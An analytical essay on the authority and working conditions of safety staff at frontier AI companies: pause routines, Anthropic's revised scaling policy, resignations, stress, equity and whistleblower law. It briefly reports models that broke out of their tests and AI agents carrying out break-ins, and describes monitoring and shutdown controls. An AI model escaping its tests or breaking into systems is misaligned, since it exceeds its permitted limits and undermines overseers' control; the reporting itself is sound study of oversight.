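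The clearest sign of authority is OpenAI's routine for responding to serious security alerts. When its monitoring system raises one, safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. According to IT之家, OpenAI has also built a "control room" that can cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds without relying on the research team's own shutdown procedure. Stopping is the default, so nobody has to persuade a product manager first. This is close to a hold, although safety staff share it with the researchers whose work is at stake. It covers what a model does during training and testing, and doesn't give anyone the right to decide whether to launch the model.

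In 2026, Anthropic also delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for new advanced models by six weeks, according to InfoCom, which cited TechCrunch. Anthropic said it made the decision independently of any security incident. Even if so, its leaders may have wanted the delay as much as its safety staff did, so it may not show how much authority the staff had.

OpenAI's own proposals suggest that companies do face pressure to release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want shared standards that would require every company to show that its safeguards are adequate before passing a set level of capability. They argue that cautious companies would otherwise be at a disadvantage, and OpenAI cites its own pause, which it chose without knowing whether rivals had comparable standards. Altman and Brockman left open how the standards would be enforced.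 If the people who run the company think pausing puts it at a disadvantage, a safety worker who needs their approval for a pause probably finds it hard to get.

### What researchers at frontier companies say

Field and colleagues' interviews are a rare source on opinion inside these companies. The team invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had done so before, and most of the others were academics.

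The interviewers asked whether companies would release AI systems that could significantly speed up AI research. Of the 20 people with a clear view, ten expected companies to keep such systems for their own use, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on factors such as the company or the government. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, in which 17 of the 25 expected companies to increasingly reserve advanced systems for internal or government use. People who expected secrecy mostly cited competition and scarce chips. Money was the reason given for expecting a release, and a start-up founder said that "holding a model back is expensive" for companies that have to show investors growing revenue.

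The researchers described commercial and strategic reasons for these decisions and hardly mentioned safety staff. That may be because nobody asked them who makes the decisions or whether a safety team had ever changed one.

All the interviewees at frontier companies said that colleagues regularly discussed the risks of AI that improves itself. One was impressed that leaders raised these worries unprompted and encouraged staff to think about them. Another said the discussions were "encouraged by the top", whereas academics might fear losing funding. Safety staff seem to have an easier time raising their subject than ethics staff, who often avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" to keep a product team's goodwill.

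Staff who are free to discuss a risk may still be unable to stop a project because of it. The interviewees were research scientists, and the paper does not identify which of them, if any, worked in safety. Some came through the professional network of the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, which trains safety researchers and funded the study, so the sample may lean towards people who already cared about these risks. People who felt ignored may also have been among the 157 who did not take part.

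Most of the formal power of safety staff concerns releases, which is a problem if companies keep their best systems to themselves, as they are expected to. A company can profit from its best model without releasing it by using it to build the next one. OpenAI's framework does cover agents for internal use that are substantially more capable than earlier ones, and it requires safeguards during development for models at the Critical level. Yet Chan said in September 2026 that models inside the laboratories "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". By November, OpenAI said that it monitored all internal uses of its frontier models that involve tools and required a safety review before employees could use a new model for practical work.

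## Leadership support and personal costs in frontier safety teams

Ethics staff often lost their influence when the senior leader who supported them left. Safety staff at frontier developers depend less on one person, because their companies have published rules on testing and safeguards. But the leaders who write those rules can withdraw them, as Anthropic's leaders did in February 2026.

### How Anthropic dropped its pledge

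Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then rules. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards. The company called the policy a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready, it would have to pause.

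Anthropic removed this commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the strictest safeguards are now only recommendations. Anthropic still promises to delay its work in some situations, but these depend on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
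|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no rival is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| One rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
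| Rivals are close behind and some are less careful | No promise to delay |

"Highly capable" here means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic rewrote the policy for the situation in the last row, which is probably also the most likely. If the company decides to go ahead in that situation largely because its rivals pose similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, must approve the risk assessment.

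Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than it looked because a footnote contained an escape clause. Williams and Freund describe the clause in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by GovAI. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", but the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent safeguards. Many people still thought the pledge was binding, and Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct them.

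In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for changing the policy. First, its tests could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. The company also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness over regulation. Finally, it doubted that any company could meet the highest standards alone, citing a RAND report that found that protecting a model from the most capable states' hackers was "currently not possible".

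These reasons are linked by competition. Anthropic argued that if it paused and its rivals did not, the least careful companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", Futurism reports. The argument is reasonable if rivals would carry on. But Anthropic wrote in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

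Safety staff had no formal vote on the change. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of applying the policy, propose revisions, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. By 8 July 2026 Anthropic had reached version 3.4, so it had revised the policy four more times in under five months. Some of those revisions may have been minor, but the company can change its rules quickly. It must publish each new version and record the differences, which is more than most ethics teams got when they lost leadership support.

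### What safety staff lost and gained

Under Anthropic's old policy, an engineer building a filter for dangerous biology questions could tell a product manager that the launch depended on the filter. Anthropic intended this, and credits the policy with pushing the company to develop better filters. This is fairly good evidence that a mandate helps safety staff, although it comes from the company that wrote the mandate.

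The new policy instead requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals such as better methods for attacking its own safeguards. The company will grade its own progress, and the goals are "not hard commitments". Anthropic says it needs public goals because safety work can require sacrifices from several parts of the company and conflict with commercial priorities. Many ethics staff could say the same of their own employers. An engineer can now tell a product manager that missing a goal will embarrass the company, which will probably persuade only some managers.

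But the old pledge could also make an evaluator's job harder. Suppose tests leave her about 50 per cent sure that a new model has crossed a danger threshold, and a pause would cost the company $500 million a month. Under the old policy, her judgement could trigger the pause, so everyone who wanted to avoid the loss had a reason to dispute her tests. Anthropic now includes her judgement in a Risk Report, published every three to six months, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide what to do, so she can be franker because less depends on what she writes.

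Williams and Freund accept a version of this argument. They disliked the rewrite at first, and still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they doubted that the company would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They also point out that Anthropic mostly still reports on itself. They suggest that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, which would have helped safety staff directly. Such commitments can disappoint too, as OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team did, but employees can at least check whether the company has met a numerical target.

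Anthropic paused some training in 2026 while it investigated models that had broken out of their tests, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. The company can evidently pause without the pledge, but whether it does now depends largely on its leaders, much as some ethics staff depended on a vice-president to speak up for them.

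### Sponsors and reorganisations at OpenAI

OpenAI's Superalignment team had a powerful sponsor in Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, who led it with Jan Leike. They resigned within hours of each other in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team that week and moved its remaining members elsewhere. That October, OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team when the team's leader left. The team had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for much more capable systems.

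These events resemble what happened to ethics teams that lost a sponsor, but here the loss of support may have led to the leaders' departures rather than followed from them. Leike said he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leadership about priorities for some time. Alignment work continued in other parts of the company.

In testimony gathered by the non-profit Palisade Research and covered by Reuters in September 2026, AI-company insiders said that their employers celebrated people who built things more than people who urged caution. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, described constant reorganisations. Ethics staff faced similar conditions, as their managers were promoted for shipping products and their contacts in product teams kept changing.

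Palisade Research has a stake in the testimony it collected, since *About Palisade* lists its aims as raising policymakers' awareness of AI risks and slowing potentially dangerous research. People who thought their company handled caution well also had little reason to contribute. The testimony therefore shows that some insiders hold these views, but not how many. Campbell's complaint is easier to check, because a company has records of when it moved teams and who reported to whom. Whether a company celebrates caution is partly a matter of impression, and an employee whose warnings were not acted on may judge it harshly.

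### Three resignations

Three researchers publicly resigned from OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026 and gave reasons that bear on conditions at work.

Mrinank Sharma, the head of safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February and planned to study poetry. His warning that "the world is in peril", quoted by Scripps News, got most of the attention, but his remarks about the company were more modest. According to a longer extract on My Privacy Blog, he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He wrote that people at the company constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most, but he saw the same difficulty in himself and in society at large. He gave no example of a decision that went wrong.

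Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week after two years there, according to CNN (2026). City AM's *Should we be worried that AI's referees are leaving the pitch?* says she worked on the ethics and policy questions around how AI systems are built, used and paid for, which makes her closer to ethics staff than to alignment researchers. She objected to advertising in ChatGPT. Users had confided their medical fears and relationship problems to it, and she argued that an advertising business would give OpenAI a reason to keep them engaged and to influence them in ways nobody understands well. She thought the company's principles "may already be" eroding. OpenAI did not respond to Scripps News but had previously said it was exploring sustainable sources of revenue. Like the engineer at the payday lender, Hitzig objected to how the company planned to make money, which is an especially hard kind of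 objection for employees to win.

Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, was not on a safety team and had researched pre-training for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. According to Nolan, he thought OpenAI's staff had not taken the stakes to heart, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first".

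Coxon was worried about where competition would lead, though he told Axios that he had never personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said in the interview (Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*). Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that he had joined Anthropic for its reputation on safety and found its efforts sincere. He had concluded that no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic did not immediately comment on his departure.

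Coxon and Anthropic therefore largely agree about the problem, since the company dropped its pledge because it thought a careful developer could not make the industry safe alone. Anthropic concluded that it should stay in the race, while Coxon concluded that he should leave. A safety worker who shares his view could have a generous budget, a supportive chief executive and the right to pause a launch, and still feel unable to do what she thinks necessary. The studies of ethics staff hardly touch on this kind of moral distress, because an analyst with more resources could have fixed the accent fault in the appointment system.

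None of the three described being punished for raising a concern. Their resignations are evidence of troubled consciences and, in Sharma's case, of pressure inside the company, but we can learn little from them about retaliation. The sample is also tiny and unusual, because people who resign quietly don't appear in the press, nor do people who complain, get what they want and stay.

Two people who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported some of Coxon's claims. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning systems far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried. In his post, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* published in Turkish, Coxon wrote that many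 executives and senior researchers phrase their views carefully for the press but admit their fears in private.

### Stress at the companies and at the UK institute

In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported growing stress and burnout among people who build and test advanced AI. Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления* summarises the report, which covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release. Several people at the institute had taken sick leave because of stress. Some researchers had resigned, citing moral fatigue, psychological strain and doubts about whether their work was safe.

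The institute sells no product, so its managers have no revenue target or launch to protect, and commercial pressure from an employer cannot explain all of the stress. But competition between companies still affects the institute through their release dates. Babel reports in the *FT* that, according to four people, tight deadlines for testing models were affecting the staff.

A release date can force testers to drop tests or work longer hours. Suppose a full set of tests takes 60 person-weeks and an outside institute has 20 testers, so they need three weeks. If the company plans to release the model in two, the testers can drop a third of the tests or work 50 per cent longer hours, because the institute has no legal power to delay the release. An ethics worker whom a product team consulted a fortnight before launch was in much the same position, although she worked for the company that set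 the date.

Some of the stress seems to come from the subject itself. A former employee told the *Financial Times* that specialists in cybersecurity and biochemistry were especially alarmed by recent advances, including models' ability to design viruses unlike any in nature. More testers or longer deadlines would not relieve that alarm. A former employee of the institute said that believing you are working on the world's most important problem can lead to a very stressful and sometimes toxic workplace. This is plausible, because someone who thinks a missed flaw could kill thousands of people will find it hard to stop work for the day, and a manager who thinks so may find it hard to make them stop.

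The *Financial Times* relied mostly on unnamed sources, and neither summary gives the share of staff on leave. If five out of 250 people were off with stress, the rate would be 2 per cent, which might not be unusual in a demanding office. The report is decent evidence that some people at the institute have become ill and that their colleagues blame the work, but like the research on burnout among ethics staff, it has no comparison group.

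### How shares raise the price of speaking

AI companies pay staff partly in shares that vest, meaning employees earn them gradually. Anthropic requires six months' service before any shares vest, and Coxon left after four, according to Free Press Journal. He gave up all the shares he would have earned there, and said he therefore had nothing to gain from talking up Anthropic's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, a rival, but this is a weak reason to doubt him because he criticised OpenAI just as publicly.

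Suppose a safety researcher receives shares worth $2 million, which vest evenly over four years after an initial six months.

| When she leaves | Share price since she joined | Shares she keeps | Shares she gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 months | Unchanged | Nothing | $2 million |
| After 6 months | Unchanged | $250,000 | $1.75 million |
| After 2 years | Tripled | $3 million | $3 million |

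After two years, the researcher would give up more by leaving than her whole grant was worth when she joined. This also makes it riskier to speak up and stay, even if nobody at the AI company threatens her. If publicly criticising the company carries a 5 per cent chance of dismissal, her expected loss is 0.05 × $3 million, or $150,000. An ethics worker at an ordinary software company with $100,000 in unvested shares would face an expected loss of $5,000 from the same risk.

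However, the same researcher keeps $3 million in shares. If she can sell them, she can afford to be unemployed for a long time, which most ethics staff cannot. Free Press Journal notes that earlier researchers who quit over safety had typically stayed for years and already had their shares. Large grants may therefore keep people quiet for a few years and then make it easy for them to speak. They may also make public critics seem more common at companies whose shares have done well.

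Nolan reports that Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June and that OpenAI was preparing its own. A listing makes it easier for staff to sell their shares, so they depend less on the company, but until it happens they have a financial reason not to alarm investors.

### Contracts, company rules and the law

Vesting normally puts only unearned shares at risk, but in May 2024 journalists revealed that departing OpenAI employees could lose shares that had already vested if they refused to promise never to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. After the reports, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, and the company dropped the terms and released former employees from them. Some people had already left under the old terms, so earlier public testimony from OpenAI may leave out people who were afraid of losing their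 savings.

In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns, or to forbid them to reveal that a non-disparagement clause exists. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously or by name, to a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Complaints about that officer can go to a board member. The company also promises to investigate reports, update the board every quarter and protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

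Few ethics staff in the interview studies described anything like this. But the reporting channel covers breaches of the policy, and the policy now requires less. In 2025, an employee who thought Anthropic was training a dangerous model without adequate safeguards could have reported a breach, but now she may only be able to report that a Risk Report is misleading or late. The promise on contracts protects "safety concerns" but does not define the term. It would clearly cover someone who feared a biological weapon, but perhaps not someone who objected to advertising, as Hitzig did.

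Anthropic enforces these rules itself, so it matters whether the law would protect an employee if the company failed to enforce them. California's SB-53 bans frontier developers from retaliating against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. They can sue if the company punishes them for it, and large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

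This covers safety staff better than ethics staff, who mostly raise concerns about unfair but lawful products. Applying it to the three resignations shows its limits.

| | Was the person's job covered? | Was the subject covered? | Was the audience covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma | Probably | Unlikely, as he described no specific danger | No, he published his letter |
| Hitzig | Probably not | No, she objected to advertising | No, she wrote for a newspaper |
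| Coxon | Probably not, since he trained models | Possibly | No, he posted on social media |

SB-53 would not have stopped any of the three from speaking, and they could not be dismissed because they had already resigned. But a colleague who made the same statement and wanted to keep her job could not rely on the law for protection.

The listings may help employees raise some safety concerns. According to Nolan, both companies will have to describe their risks to investors in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Safety staff and other employees, such as pre-training researchers, could report a filing to the commission if they believe it misleads investors about safety, and US law protects people who do so from retaliation.

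### A letter that the companies endorsed

In July 2026, AI-company employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,300 people, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had signed it by September, according to Nolan. The signatories called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

The letter is some evidence against the idea that voicing safety concerns at these companies is dangerous. Ethics staff usually raised concerns alone and bore the consequences themselves. When a thousand people sign together, each faces less risk because a manager can hardly punish them all. Nobody in the studies of ethics staff described colleagues acting on this scale with their employer's support.

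But the endorsement also makes the letter a poor test of whether dissent harms people's careers. It takes little courage to sign a statement that the chief executive agrees with, and some people may have signed for that reason. The letter also asked only for the means to slow down, which a company can support without promising to use them. A better test would be a letter that most safety staff supported and the leaders opposed, such as one asking Anthropic to restore its pledge. If people signed it under their own names and their careers did not suffer, it would be fair to conclude that safety staff can safely disagree with their employers.

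The signatories' share of staff is also unclear, because it depends on whether one counts only researchers or everyone at companies as large as Meta. The number of signatories doesn't show how many of them worked in safety.

Public pressure may have had more effect in September. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, report that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post. Within days, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX AI backed the idea of slowing the most powerful models. Babel suggests that Coxon's resignation prompted the proposal, but both may have had a common cause, such as the summer's break-ins by AI agents. The July letter had already asked for something similar.

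The leaders had no concrete plan, and Babel notes that nobody knew how to check that companies were complying or how to avoid breaking competition law. Still, if rivals agreed to slow down together, Anthropic would lose its main reason for dropping the pledge. Anthropic has already promised in its policy to match its rivals once it has strong evidence that they have contained the risk, and to delay its work if necessary.
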